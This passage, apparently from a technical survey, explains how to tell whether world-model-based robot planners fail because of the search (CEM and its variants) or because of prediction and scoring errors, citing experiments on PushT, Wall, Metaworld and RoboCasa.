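Much of the error involved the robot's hand. In 243 pairs, both plans put the object in place but only one also brought the hand to its goal. Costs computed from real outcomes ranked 99 percent of these pairs correctly, compared with 34 percent for costs computed from predicted outcomes.

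RoboCasa showed the same pattern on a separate set of tasks. With DINO-WM, the AUROC for plans taken from demonstrations was 0.89 on real outcomes and 0.55 on predicted outcomes. With V-JEPA-2-AC, it was 0.97 on real outcomes and 0.38 on predicted ones, though on only eight tasks.

### How large the prediction errors must be

A scoring failure puts a lower limit on the size of the prediction errors. Write the predicted cost as the real-outcome cost plus an error, $c(a) = c_{\text{real}}(a) + \epsilon(a)$. The known solution has a real-outcome cost of 0, so its predicted cost is just $\epsilon(\bar a)$. If a failed candidate $a$ has a predicted cost no higher than this, then

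$$\epsilon(\bar a) - \epsilon(a) \ge c_{\text{real}}(a)$$

The difference between the two errors must be at least as large as the real gap between the plans. In the door example, the error is $1.00$ for the known solution and $0.79 - 1.67 = -0.88$ for CEM's candidate. These errors differ by 1.88, which exceeds the real gap of 1.67. An error that raises all costs equally cancels out, so it cannot change the label.

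Jia and colleagues also derive a condition under which a search label is likely. Suppose that every candidate has a real-outcome cost of at least $\Delta$, and that the errors have mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The failure then gets a search label with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$\Delta \ge \sigma \sqrt{8 \log \frac{2(|\mathcal C| + 1)}{\delta}}$$

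where $|\mathcal C|$ is the number of candidates. For 9,000 candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, the gap has to be about ten times $\sigma$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a search label can easily occur with a smaller gap.

The derivation also assumes that the set of candidate plans is fixed independently of the errors. CEM violates this assumption because it keeps sampling where the predicted cost is low, so searching harder can turn up more overrated plans. Jia and colleagues therefore use the formula to make predictions about the planner and test them by experiment.

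### A search four times as large

If PushT fails because of the search and Metaworld because of the score, a larger search should help mainly on PushT. Jia and colleagues raised the number of candidates per iteration from 300 to 1,200. For every task, they recorded how much the predicted cost and the real-outcome cost of CEM's lowest-cost final candidate changed.

They predicted that the rank correlation between these changes would be above 0.2 on PushT and below 0.2 on Metaworld. The correlation was 0.51 with DINO-WM and 0.24 with JEPA-WM on PushT, and -0.10 and -0.02 on Metaworld. The larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 Metaworld tasks with either model, but the real outcomes did not improve accordingly. The difference between the two environments is clear for DINO-WM, but for JEPA-WM its 95 percent interval runs from -0.10 to 0.61, which includes zero.

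The success counts are less clear. With the larger search, each model fully succeeded on 70 of the 96 official PushT episodes, up from 62 for DINO-WM and 68 for JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, full successes fell from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM but rose from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM. That rise could be due to chance (p = 0.21), but it was larger than Jia and colleagues had predicted.

Within PushT, the labels did not predict which failures more search would repair. Across both models, the larger search repaired 16 of 52 search failures and 3 of 10 scoring failures, almost the same rate. iCEM, a variant of CEM that samples smoother action sequences, reached 71 and 78 successes without additional candidates. For these tasks, changing which action sequences were sampled was at least as useful as making the search four times larger.

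### Starting from demonstrations or averaging them

Jia and colleagues next tested whether the type of failure determines how recorded demonstrations can help. For each task, they retrieved short demonstration segments in which the robot's start and end positions resembled those of the task. They excluded the trajectory that contained the known solution.

One method adds the 100 closest stretches of demonstration to CEM's final candidates and executes the plan with the lowest predicted cost. On the official PushT episodes, DINO-WM had 78 full successes with this method, compared with 62 for CEM alone, and JEPA-WM had 82 instead of 68. The method still solved every episode that CEM had solved. All 30 of the episodes it repaired had been search failures, and none of the 10 scoring failures improved. On the 112 Metaworld tasks, however, a demonstration had the lowest predicted cost only once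 with DINO-WM and never with JEPA-WM.

The main comparison was between two other methods. A warm start adds the 100 stretches to CEM's first set of candidates, and the search then continues as usual. Averaging executes the mean of the 30 closest stretches without using the world model. Jia and colleagues predicted that the warm start would do better on PushT and Wall, where most failures were search failures, and that averaging would do at least as well on RoboCasa, where all failures were scoring failures. They had already found that averaging did better on Metaworld and confirmed this on new tasks. The table shows full successes and gives results for both models where they tested two.

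| Setting | Tasks | Warm start | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 96 | 80 and 79 | 44 |
| Wall | 64 | 59 | 3 |
| Metaworld, new tasks | 168 | 100 and 102 | 127 |
| RoboCasa | 90 | 77 and 77 | 88 |

Averaging does badly on Wall because the retrieved paths go through the door at different times, and their mean often misses it.

The strongest evidence on Metaworld comes from a control in which every method chose from the same 30 stretches. At least one of the 30 fully solved the task in 159 of 168 cases. Choosing the stretch with the lowest predicted cost solved 84 tasks with DINO-WM and 87 with JEPA-WM, while choosing by real-outcome cost solved 134 and 135. Good plans were therefore usually available, and the metric usually selected one when it was given real images.

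Averaging's advantage over the warm start is harder to interpret. The retrieval step uses the goal position of the hand, and full success requires the hand to be there. When Jia and colleagues removed this information, averaging solved 13 Metaworld tasks instead of 127. In more than half of the tasks that averaging solved and the warm start did not, the warm start had placed the object correctly and only the hand was in the wrong position. If success depends on the object alone, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. On RoboCasa, executing the single closest stretch also solved 88 tasks, so the result there is little evidence that averaging helps.

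### Changing only the predictor

PushT and Metaworld differ in many ways besides the type of failure. To isolate the predictor's effect, Jia and colleagues made the predictor less accurate and kept the PushT tasks, encoder, metric and planner unchanged. They quantised the predictor, which means rounding its weights to a small number of possible values (at most eight for 3-bit weights).

The table shows what share of CEM's failures on 32 development tasks were scoring failures, and how many of 96 new episodes the warm start solved. Averaging, which does not use the model, solved 53 of the 96 episodes in every case.

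| Precision | DINO-WM: scoring share | DINO-WM: warm start | JEPA-WM: scoring share | JEPA-WM: warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 22% | 86 | 33% | 85 |
| 6 bits | 80% | 57 | 0% | 85 |
| 5 bits | 90% | 44 | 38% | 86 |
| 4 bits | 91% | 6 | 73% | 67 |
| 3 bits | 100% | 0 | 100% | 1 |

Predictor errors alone were enough to turn search failures into scoring failures. Some of the percentages are based on very few cases, since JEPA-WM failed only three development tasks at 6 bits.

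The better remedy also changed, but one step later than the majority label. With JEPA-WM at 4 bits, most failures were scoring failures, but the warm start still solved 67 episodes, compared with 53 for averaging. The label describes only the failures, and CEM still solved about two thirds of the development tasks at that precision. A warm start keeps most of CEM's successes, while averaging replaces its plan on every task. The differences between the remedies are too small near the change to show exactly where it happens.

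Moving the goal farther away can also change the mix of failures. On PushT, 3 of DINO-WM's 20 failures were scoring failures when goals were 30 simulator steps away, compared with 13 of 25 at 60 steps. For JEPA-WM, 18 of 19 failures at 60 steps were still search failures. A label therefore applies only to the model and goal distance tested, and a tester should repeat the test after changing either.

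### What a label depends on

The test compares one known solution with one set of candidates, and changing either could change the label. If the tester saves only some of the candidates, an unsaved one might have scored better than the known solution, in which case an apparent search failure would be a scoring failure. This could have happened on the PushT development tasks, where Jia and colleagues saved 900 of the 9,000 candidates, and on Wall, where they saved only the last 300. On the official PushT episodes, they compared the known solution separately with all candidates, the final set and the executed plan, and all three comparisons gave the same labels.

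They also tried other successful plans as the reference. In all 20 failures on the PushT development tasks, most of the successful altered copies of the known solution gave the same label as the original. The label stayed the same in 49 of 50 cases on Metaworld and in 170 of 187 with the quantised PushT models.

A weak reference solution makes scoring failures look more common than they are. If the reference scores better than every candidate, the search missed a better-scoring plan, even if the reference is mediocre. If it scores worse, another solution might still have scored better, so it is worth trying a second or third reference before concluding that the score is at fault.

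The reference's final state also has to match the goal image. In the PushT, Metaworld and RoboCasa tests, the goal image is the last frame of the replayed known solution, so the match is exact. A demonstration from another source might open the door correctly but leave the hand far from its position in the goal image. Its cost would then be high even with perfect predictions, and the tester would wrongly record a scoring failure. The tester can catch this problem by first computing the cost of the reference's real outcome.

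More search can fail to fix a failure that was labeled a search failure. On PushT, searching four times as much left 36 of the 52 search failures unfixed. The translation results show a worse possibility, in which the search misses a good output but a perfect search would return a bad one that scores even higher.

Changing the search can help even when a failure is labelled a scoring failure. On the 112 Metaworld tasks, every failure was a scoring failure, yet a warm start from demonstrations raised full successes from 45 to 88 with DINO-WM. The warm-started search reached about the same predicted cost as ordinary CEM but stayed close to the recorded movements, where a low predicted cost was more likely to mean success. Ng reasons that if 95 percent of errors come from the scoring function, improving the search can remove only about 5 percent. That limit applies to a search that optimises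 the same score more thoroughly, but a warm start also changes which plans the search considers.

Known solutions can be hard to obtain for tasks without demonstrations. A script can sometimes supply one, as on Wall, and so can any other planner that succeeds. If known solutions exist only for easy tasks, the labels may not represent the failures that matter most. The evidence for search failures comes from two simple two-dimensional tasks, and all of the tests were run in simulation.

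### What the diagnosis adds to trying both remedies

Jia and colleagues used the labels to build a rule for choosing between the warm start and averaging. The rule selects the warm start if the share of all tasks that CEM fails because of scoring is smaller than the share that averaging fails. They fixed the rule's choices before running the 96 new PushT episodes at five levels of precision with each of two models. Following the rule solved 678 of the 960 runs, compared with 530 for always averaging and 517 for always using the warm start.

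A tester could have made the same ten choices without labels by using the warm start wherever ordinary CEM solved more development tasks than averaging did. Trying both remedies on the development tasks also led to the same choices in all nine settings where Jia and colleagues ran both.

The labels carried some information about individual failures. For 188 of CEM's failures on the new episodes, one of the two remedies worked and the other did not. The remedy that matched the label worked in 151 of these, compared with about 136 expected if the labels were shuffled within each setting. This evidence comes mainly from DINO-WM, and the result for JEPA-WM was not significant. But across all 446 failures, choosing the remedy by label repaired 277, slightly fewer than the 287 repaired by using one remedy per setting.

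When both remedies are ready to run, a tester should try them on development tasks. The diagnosis is more useful when the remedies take more work, such as training a new predictor or encoder, because it can show which one to try first. Jia and colleagues' work on RoboCasa is a small example, in which the tests had suggested that the predictor was at fault. A revised metric ranked retrieved demonstrations better, raising the AUROC on predictions from 0.55 to 0.77 with DINO-WM. But across both models, CEM with the revised metric solved only 8 tasks it had failed before and failed 9 it had solved. Fine-tuning the predictor on demonstrations from the same kitchen gained 17 tasks and lost 6, raising successes from 75 to 82 of 90 with DINO-WM and from 80 to 84 with V-JEPA-2-AC.

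## Testing the planner: how much failure the search adds

The known-solution test requires a plan that works, and it labels one failure at a time. A tester can also examine the planner by itself, starting with a small problem whose best plan is easy to calculate. The tester can then replace the planner with another on the real task and count how many failures disappear.

### A small problem with a known answer

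Suppose a dot on a line starts at distance $d$ from its goal and moves by $a_t$ at each of $H$ steps. The cost is the squared distance left at the end, plus a penalty on large movements:

$$C = \Big(d - \sum_{t=1}^{H} a_t\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{H} a_t^2$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives equal movements of $d/(H+\lambda)$ and a lowest cost of $\lambda d^2/(H+\lambda)$. With $d = 3$, $H = 5$ and $\lambda = 1$, every movement is 0.5 and the lowest cost is 1.5. The problem contains no learned model, so any gap between the planner's cost and 1.5 comes from the search or from a bug in its code.

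The tester then raises the horizon and the number of action coordinates until the gap appears, and compares the plan size at that point with that of the real task, which is 50 numbers for PushT. The cost in this test has only one minimum, so a second version should put a wall with a door between the dot and its goal. The shortest route is still easy to work out, but a dot that heads straight for the goal gets stuck.

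The more coordinates a plan has, the less likely a random sample is to get them all right. Suppose a plan works only if every coordinate falls in a range that a random draw hits half the time. With 10 coordinates, about one plan in 1,000 works, and 300 samples have a 25 percent chance of including one. With 50 coordinates, the chance is less than one in 100 billion, even with 9,000 samples. CEM does much better when the scores of failed plans point toward working ones, but not when all failed plans score equally badly. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *IMWM* that CEM has a limit of this kind regardless of how the predictor is trained. Their planner missed good plans even with the true dynamics.

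*DiSProD* (2023), which presents a differentiable planner, includes a test of this type on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. The test adds action variables that do not move the car but are penalized unless they stay near zero. With all other settings fixed, CEM and MPPI both did worse as the number of variables grew. MPPI is a related planner that averages its samples, giving more weight to those that score better. CEM needed 100 times as many samples to match DiSProD's planner. Longer horizons have a similar effect, and *CEM-GD* (2021) notes that CEM's reward also becomes more variable.

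### A bound from a second planner

The best plan for the real task is unknown, but a second planner can still reveal failures that the first could have avoided. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, by Yin, Xie and colleagues, uses this comparison to bound how much failure the search adds.

Let $F(P)$ be the share of episodes that the agent fails with planner $P$, while the model, cost and budget stay fixed. The budget covers both the number of candidates and the number of times the agent may replan. Let $E_{\text{model}}$ be the lowest failure rate that any planner could reach under these conditions. The search error of the released planner $P_0$ is the rest of its failures:

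$$E_{\text{search}} = F(P_0) - E_{\text{model}}$$

Measuring $E_{\text{model}}$ would mean trying every possible planner. But no planner $P_1$ can fail less often than the best one, so $E_{\text{model}} \le F(P_1)$, and therefore

$$E_{\text{search}} \ge F(P_0) - F(P_1)$$

Yin and colleagues applied this to DINO-WM, JEPA-WM and DDP-WM, running each on PushT, Wall and PointMaze. DDP-WM differs from DINO-WM only in its predictor. In 1,188 episodes, the released CEM planners failed 135 times and a modified version failed 61 times. The search therefore caused at least $(135 - 61)/135 \approx 55$ percent of the reported failures.

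The two failure rates are estimates, $F_0 = 0.114$ and $F_1 = 0.051$, so the bound needs a margin for chance. The one-sided 95 percent limit on their difference is

$$F_0 - F_1 - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{F_0(1-F_0)}{n} + \frac{F_1(1-F_1)}{n}} \approx 0.062 - 0.018 = 0.044$$

with $n = 1{,}188$. Dividing by $F_0$ gives a limit of 38 percent. This formula ignores the fact that both planners ran the same tasks, and taking the pairing into account raises the limit to about 42 percent.

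The table splits the same failures by model and then by task.

| Group | Episodes | Released CEM | Modified CEM | Search error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 450 | 28 | 10 | 64% |
| DDP-WM | 450 | 36 | 18 | 50% |
| JEPA-WM | 288 | 71 | 33 | 54% |
| PushT | 396 | 65 | 43 | 34% |
| Wall and PointMaze | 792 | 70 | 18 | 74% |

The modified planner did better in all nine combinations of model and task, although some differences are small. It solved 98 episodes that the released planner had failed, and failed 24 that the released planner had solved. The bound applies to the overall rate and cannot be used to identify which part caused a particular failure.

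A third planner might avoid some of the 61 remaining failures, so the model may not have caused all of them. "Model error" here also includes faults in the metric and the representation, because the second planner uses the same cost.

The bound holds only if the second planner gets all its information about the task from the model's costs or their gradients. Yin and colleagues therefore exclude trained policies, simulators and hand-written controllers. Otherwise, a planner could ignore the model and solve every task, which would wrongly suggest that the model had caused no failures. A warm start from recorded demonstrations also breaks this condition, because the demonstrations contain information that the model may lack.

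### Five actions at a time

The modified planner changes only how CEM samples actions. These predictors take a block of five consecutive actions at each step, but the released planner samples each of the five independently. The random movements largely cancel out, so most samples do not move the pusher far within a block.

To see how much of the exploration goes into the average movement, let $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_k$ be the random parts of the $k$ actions in a block, for one coordinate, and $\bar\varepsilon$ their mean. The deviations from the mean sum to zero, which gives

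$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \varepsilon_j^2 = k\bar\varepsilon^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} (\varepsilon_j - \bar\varepsilon)^2$$

If the random parts are independent with mean zero and variances $\sigma_j^2$, the left side has the expected value $\sum_j \sigma_j^2$. The variance of $\bar\varepsilon$ is $\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_j \sigma_j^2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[k\bar\varepsilon^2\big] = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j^2$$

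The block mean therefore receives $1/k$ of the exploration, or one fifth when $k = 5$. This fraction is the same whatever the variances are, so CEM cannot correct it by refitting its Gaussian after each iteration.

In the PushT training data, neighbouring actions are similar, and 79 percent of the variance lies in the block means. These means have a standard deviation of 0.89 in the planner's units, compared with $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ in CEM's first iteration. Movements of at least 0.89 make up 4.7 percent of the planner's first samples.

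Yin and colleagues' version, rate-matched CEM, samples one action per block and repeats it five times, which raises that figure to 37 percent. On PushT it searches over 10 numbers instead of 50, with the same 9,000 candidates. To check that such coarse plans can solve the task, Yin and colleagues replaced each block of actions in 21 recorded trajectories with its mean. All 21 still reached the recorded state 25 steps later.

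On PushT with JEPA-WM, rate-matched CEM mainly reduced failures in which the block ended in the right place but the pusher did not. These made up 18 of the released planner's 34 failures and 5 of rate-matched CEM's 21. Each planner had 16 other failures.

### Which part of the change helped

Rate-matched CEM repeats actions, searches a smaller space and makes larger movements on average. Yin and colleagues tested variants to separate these effects. The table shows total failures on PushT, Wall and PointMaze, and a dash marks a combination they did not run.

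| Sampling method | DDP-WM (450 episodes) | DINO-WM (450) | JEPA-WM (288) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released: independent actions, standard deviation 1 | 36 | 28 | 71 |
| Rate-matched: one action per block, standard deviation 1 | 18 | 10 | 33 |
| Interpolation between one decision per block | 17 | – | – |
| One action per block, standard deviation 0.45 | 44 | – | – |
| Independent actions, standard deviation $\sqrt{5}$ | 14 | 18 | 99 |
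| Coloured noise | – | – | 75 |

Interpolation keeps the gain without repeating any action. A smaller search space alone does not produce the gain, which disappears when the block means start at the released planner's scale of 0.45. On PushT with DDP-WM, a planner that searched block by block for 15 iterations and then let all 50 numbers vary independently failed 13 times, compared with 19 for the released planner.

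For DDP-WM, the size of the block means seems to matter more than their share of the exploration. Sampling independent actions with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5}$ raises the scale of the block means to 1 but leaves their share at one fifth, and this variant had the fewest failures. With JEPA-WM, however, it did worse than the released planner. Coloured noise, in which neighbouring actions resemble one another, gives the block means 86 percent of the exploration at about the same scale as rate-matched CEM, but it didn't help JEPA-WM overall. The one-fifth share is therefore only part of the explanation, but the bound doesn't depend on why the second planner does better.

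The variant with 14 failures would have raised DDP-WM's bound from 50 to 61 percent. Yin and colleagues kept the bound from rate-matched CEM, which they had chosen before these runs. Picking the best of several planners on the same episodes favours lucky runs and can inflate the bound.

### A planner that the change made worse

The NeverGrad planner released with JEPA-WM executes the single candidate with the lowest predicted cost, whereas CEM executes an average. Sampling one action per block raised NeverGrad's successes from 35 to 54 of 96 on Wall and from 75 to 90 on PointMaze, but lowered them from 52 to 34 on PushT.

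Yin and colleagues examined the first 24 PushT tasks to find out why. A repeated action moves the pusher the same way five times, and PushT sets no limit on the action's size. With the NeverGrad planner, 35.4 percent of the movements over a block were outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7 percent when CEM used repeated actions. The model underestimated the cost of the plans NeverGrad found. Their median predicted cost was 0.132, but the states they reached had a median cost of 0.535.

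Yin and colleagues count these avoidable failures as search error, so their term covers more than search failure in the known-solution test. If an overrated plan has a lower predicted cost than the known solution, Jia and colleagues would count that as a scoring failure. The 55 percent bound is not comparable with Jia and colleagues' counts, and a large search error does not mean that a larger search would help.

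### More candidates or more iterations

The simplest way to test the search budget is to vary the number of candidates and iterations while recording the predicted cost and the success rate. If more search lowers the predicted cost and raises success, the original budget was too small. If the predicted cost falls but success does not rise, as in Jia and colleagues' larger search on Metaworld, the tester should examine the predictor and the metric. If the predicted cost hardly changes, the planner may have found the best plan or settled in a local minimum, and trying a different random seed or optimiser can help tell which.

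Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran this test without replanning. The table gives success rates in percent for DINO-WM on Wall and LeWorldModel on the other two tasks.

| Candidates × iterations | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 30 | 39 | 64 | 77 |
| 900 × 30 | 45 | 59 | 76 |
| 300 × 60 | 28 | 64 | 75 |

Neither larger budget gave a significant gain. Tian and colleagues also executed CEM's current plan after every iteration, which shows when a search goes wrong. On Wall, success peaked at 56 percent after 11 iterations, then fell to 39 percent after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. Stopping early, at an iteration chosen on separate problems, also gave 56 percent. At least 28 percent of the failures after 30 iterations were therefore search error in Yin and colleagues' terms, because a shorter search would have avoided them.

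Zhang and Li executed all of CEM's final candidates to see whether failures came from the candidates or from the choice among them. After a small search of 320 candidates on PointMaze with JEPA-WM, 90 percent of episodes had a successful plan in the final round, but the lowest-cost candidate succeeded in only 56 percent. Better selection would have helped more there than a wider search. On PushT and Wall, at most 36 percent of episodes had any successful candidate, so the planner needed better candidates first.

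After the full search of 9,000 candidates, the lowest-cost candidate and a randomly chosen one from the final round succeeded about equally often. Executing the average instead of the lowest-cost candidate raised or lowered success by up to 7 points. Even if the final round contains no successful plan, CEM may have found one in an earlier iteration and later dropped it, as the Wall results show.

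### Changing the optimiser

Replacing CEM with a different kind of optimiser tests whether the search method suits the task. The earlier comparison by Terver and colleagues covered Wall and Metaworld reach. The same DINO-WM baseline gave these success rates, in percent, on other tasks:

| Planner | PointMaze | PushT | Metaworld reach with a wall | RoboCasa place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 81.6 | 66.0 | 35.1 | 21.7 |
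| NeverGrad | 54.2 | 47.6 | 27.9 | 27.1 |
| Adam | 14.8 | 8.0 | 49.9 | 21.5 |

Planning with Adam works well when steadily reducing the cost leads to the goal, and badly when the agent first has to take a detour. On the Wall task, plans from ordinary gradient descent either ran into the wall or took the dot to the edge of the image, where the predicted cost had a local minimum. If a sampling planner succeeds where a gradient planner gets stuck, the model can support a good plan and the failure comes from the optimiser.

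Plots of the predicted cost during the search can also distinguish other causes of failure. Terver and colleagues plotted this cost for a Metaworld episode that both sampling planners, NeverGrad and CEM, failed. With NeverGrad, the arm stayed stuck against the wall and the cost remained high, while with CEM the arm came close to the goal but lacked precision. NeverGrad's slower convergence was a disadvantage on PushT, where a slightly misplaced pusher misses the block.

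The choice of optimiser can change which model looks better. On Metaworld reach, Terver and colleagues' model scored 58 percent with CEM, compared with 45 percent for the DINO-WM baseline, but with Adam it scored 55 percent and DINO-WM scored 62. These rates varied by 8 to 10 points between training checkpoints, so the ranking is uncertain. On Wall, Yin and colleagues found that replacing DINO-WM's predictor with DDP-WM's removed 2 of 13 failures, while keeping DINO-WM's predictor and switching to rate-matched CEM removed 11.

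Such comparisons give a valid bound only when the budgets match. Terver and colleagues gave CEM and NeverGrad the same number of candidates, but gave Adam a different kind of budget, 500 gradient steps by default. Tuning effort also matters, as they chose CEM's settings after a careful grid search and report that success is very sensitive to those settings.

### What replanning hides

Because replanning can make up for a bad plan, a high success rate can conceal a weak search. Zhang and Li measured this by combining two search budgets with two schedules. With JEPA-WM, the success rates in percent were:

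| Task | 320 candidates, one plan | 320 candidates, replanning | 9,000 candidates, one plan | 9,000 candidates, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 61.8 | 89.6 | 77.1 | 91.0 |
| PushT | 12.5 | 36.1 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| Wall | 27.1 | 54.9 | 73.6 | 87.5 |

On PointMaze, the larger search adds 15 points when the agent plans once but only about 1 point when it replans. Anyone who tested only the replanning agent would conclude that the search budget hardly matters.

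Replanning also increases the total amount of search, because the agent in this test planned six times per episode. A gain from replanning may therefore come from the new observations or from the extra candidates, and separating the two requires the same total search for both schedules. Zhang and Li ran another comparison on PushT this way. The agent solved 70 of 144 episodes with a single large search and 52 of 144 with repeated small searches.

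Counting the failures left after each planning round shows how many failures replanning fixes. Yin and colleagues did this for DINO-WM and DDP-WM on Wall and PointMaze, in 600 episodes per planner. After one round, the released planner had 179 failures and rate-matched CEM had 110. After three rounds, the counts were 33 and 6, respectively. With the same models and planners, the bound on search error rose from 39 percent after the first round to 82 percent after the third, so reports should give the number of rounds along with the bound.

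If failures fall quickly from round to round, the agent can recover from its early mistakes. In Tian and colleagues' Wall test, the first plan solved 54 percent of the problems, and a second plan raised this to 88 percent. If failures hardly fall, the planner may be repeating a mistake, or its first plan may have left the agent in a position that is hard to recover from. With DDP-WM on PushT, three rounds reduced the released planner's failures only from 23 to 19 of 150, and rate-matched CEM's from 20 to 14.

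## Testing the predictor: errors that change the choice of action

If a larger search lowers the predicted cost without improving the outcome, the predictor or the metric may be wrong. Testers usually check a predictor by measuring its prediction error. This exposes a broken predictor but is a poor measure of how well the planner will choose, because a planner only compares candidates. An error matters if it changes which candidate looks best.

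### Rollout error and a baseline that predicts no movement

To measure rollout error, the tester takes a recorded stretch, gives the predictor the first latent and the recorded actions, and lets it predict $H$ steps from its own outputs. The last prediction is then compared with the latent of the real image. The resulting number is hard to interpret because every encoder has its own scale. Dividing it by the error of a baseline that predicts no movement solves this:

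$$R_H = \frac{\sum \lVert \hat z_H - z_H \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert z_0 - z_H \rVert^2}$$

Both sums run over the same recorded stretches. A ratio of 0 means perfect prediction, and 1 means the predictor does no better than assuming nothing moves. The tester should compute the ratio at every step up to the planning horizon, because errors accumulate and a predictor that is accurate after one step may be useless after five.

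A ratio near or above 1 points to a serious fault, such as wrongly scaled actions or misaligned frames. A low ratio rules out such faults only for the recorded actions, and the planner also tries others.

The ratio is also useful because, unlike raw prediction error, it does not automatically improve when the latents collapse. When Min and colleagues removed LeWorldModel's Gaussian training term, the raw prediction error after five planning steps fell to about two millionths, but success on PushT fell from 92 to 2 percent. In a collapsed model all latents are nearly identical, so the baseline's error shrinks along with the model's.

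Another quick check is to shuffle the actions between recordings. If the prediction error hardly changes, the predictions barely depend on the actions. Min and colleagues tried this on 20 combinations of model and task, and the one-step error rose in all of them. The smallest increase was 34 percent, for DreamerV3 on PushT. All the models' predictions therefore depended on the actions, though the models may still have predicted the effects of those actions incorrectly.

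*World-in-World* (2026), which benchmarks world models inside complete agents, found that visual quality did not guarantee success and that controllability mattered more. *GigaWorld-1*, a study of world models for evaluating robot policies, likewise found that consistency over long rollouts and correct responses to robot actions mattered more than short-term realism.

### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers train the predictor to assign the highest possible likelihood to its training data, then use it to maximise a reward that was not used in that training. Improving the likelihood does not necessarily increase the reward.

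They tested this on two simulated tasks with numerical states instead of images: balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run. They trained 1,000 predictors for the cart and 2,400 for the cheetah, and compared each one's likelihood with the reward its planner earned. When they measured likelihood on expert trajectories, planners using predictors with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, though with many exceptions. They found no clear trend when they measured it on data covering the whole state space.

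They also ran the planner after every round of training on the cart task. With probabilistic predictors trained on the whole state space, reward peaked and then declined while the validation loss was still slowly improving. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would therefore have kept a predictor that was worse for control than an earlier one.

In their most direct experiment, they searched for small changes to one predictor's last layer, which held about 1 percent of the parameters, that lowered the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. Two predictors with almost the same likelihood can therefore lead to very different rewards, although ordinary training does not search for the worse one.

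One cause is that planning takes the agent to states and actions that are rare in the training data. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound that includes this effect. Let $J_M(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $J_{\hat M}(\pi)$ its return in the learned model. Then

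$$|J_{\hat M}(\pi) - J_M(\pi)| \le \frac{\sqrt 2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\epsilon_{\hat M}} + 2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon_{\hat M}$ bounds the model's average error on the data-collecting policy's states and actions, $\epsilon_\pi$ bounds how far $\pi$ departs from that policy, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The $\epsilon_\pi$ term remains even if the model predicts the training data perfectly.

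The bound is also very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no return can exceed 100, but the factor in front of the brackets is about 14,000. Even if $\pi$ is the data-collecting policy, the bound only falls below 100 when $\epsilon_{\hat M}$ is below about 0.00005. A low average error therefore gives little assurance about a particular decision.

### A small error can be worse than a large one

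Suppose the goal is at 0 on a line, and candidates A and B would really end at 1 and 2, so A is the better choice. Each candidate's score is the squared distance from its predicted outcome to the goal, and lower is better. The table compares three predictors.

| Predicted A and B | Mean squared error | Predicted costs | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 16 | 25 and 36 | A, correct |
| 1.6 and 1.4 | 0.36 | 2.56 and 1.96 | B, wrong |
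| -2 and -1 | 9 | 4 and 1 | B, wrong |

Predictions of 5 for A and 6 for B are both too high by 4, so A still looks better. Predictions of 1.6 and 1.4 are much more accurate, but the first is too high and the second too low, which reverses the order. Predictions of -2 and -1 are both too low by 3. The gap between them is correct, but both are past the goal, so B looks closer.

The mean squared error of any set of candidates splits into two parts. For $K$ candidates, let $p_j$ be the predicted latent, $z_j$ the latent of the real outcome, $e_j = p_j - z_j$ the error and $\bar e$ the mean error. Then

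$$\frac1K \sum_j \lVert e_j \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar e \rVert^2 + \frac1K \sum_j \lVert e_j - \bar e \rVert^2$$

The formula has no cross term because the deviations $e_j - \bar e$ sum to zero. The term $\lVert \bar e \rVert^2$ is the shared error, which shifts every candidate by the same amount. The remainder is the candidate-specific error, which distorts the differences between candidates. In the example, the errors of 16 and 9 are entirely shared, and the error of 0.36 is entirely candidate-specific.

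Shared error can still affect the choice. Subtracting $\bar e$ from all predictions removes it, and the predicted cost of candidate $i$ minus that of candidate $j$ then falls by

$$2\langle \bar e,\; p_i - p_j \rangle$$

where the angle brackets are the inner product. For the predictions -2 and -1, this is $2 \times (-3) \times (-1) = 6$. The real cost of A minus that of B is $1 - 4 = -3$, and the shared error turns it into $+3$.

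The effect of a shared error depends on its direction as well as its size. On a line, the error always points towards or away from the other candidates, but latents have many more dimensions. If the candidates differ only from left to right and the shared error points upwards, the inner product is zero and the choice stays the same however large the error is.

### The same candidates with predicted and real outcomes

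Min and colleagues tested how much of the correct order of candidates prediction preserves. For each of 64 starts per task, they took 300 candidates from the last round of LeWorldModel's planner and ran them all in the simulator. They ranked the candidates by predicted cost and by real-outcome cost, and compared both rankings with the physical error. On PushT, the physical error is the larger of two numbers: the block's distance from its target divided by 20 units, and its angle error divided by 20 degrees.

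The table gives the average rank correlation with physical error for LeWorldModel.

| Task | Predicted cost | Real-outcome cost |
|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| TwoRoom | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Reacher | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Cube | 0.02 | 0.03 |

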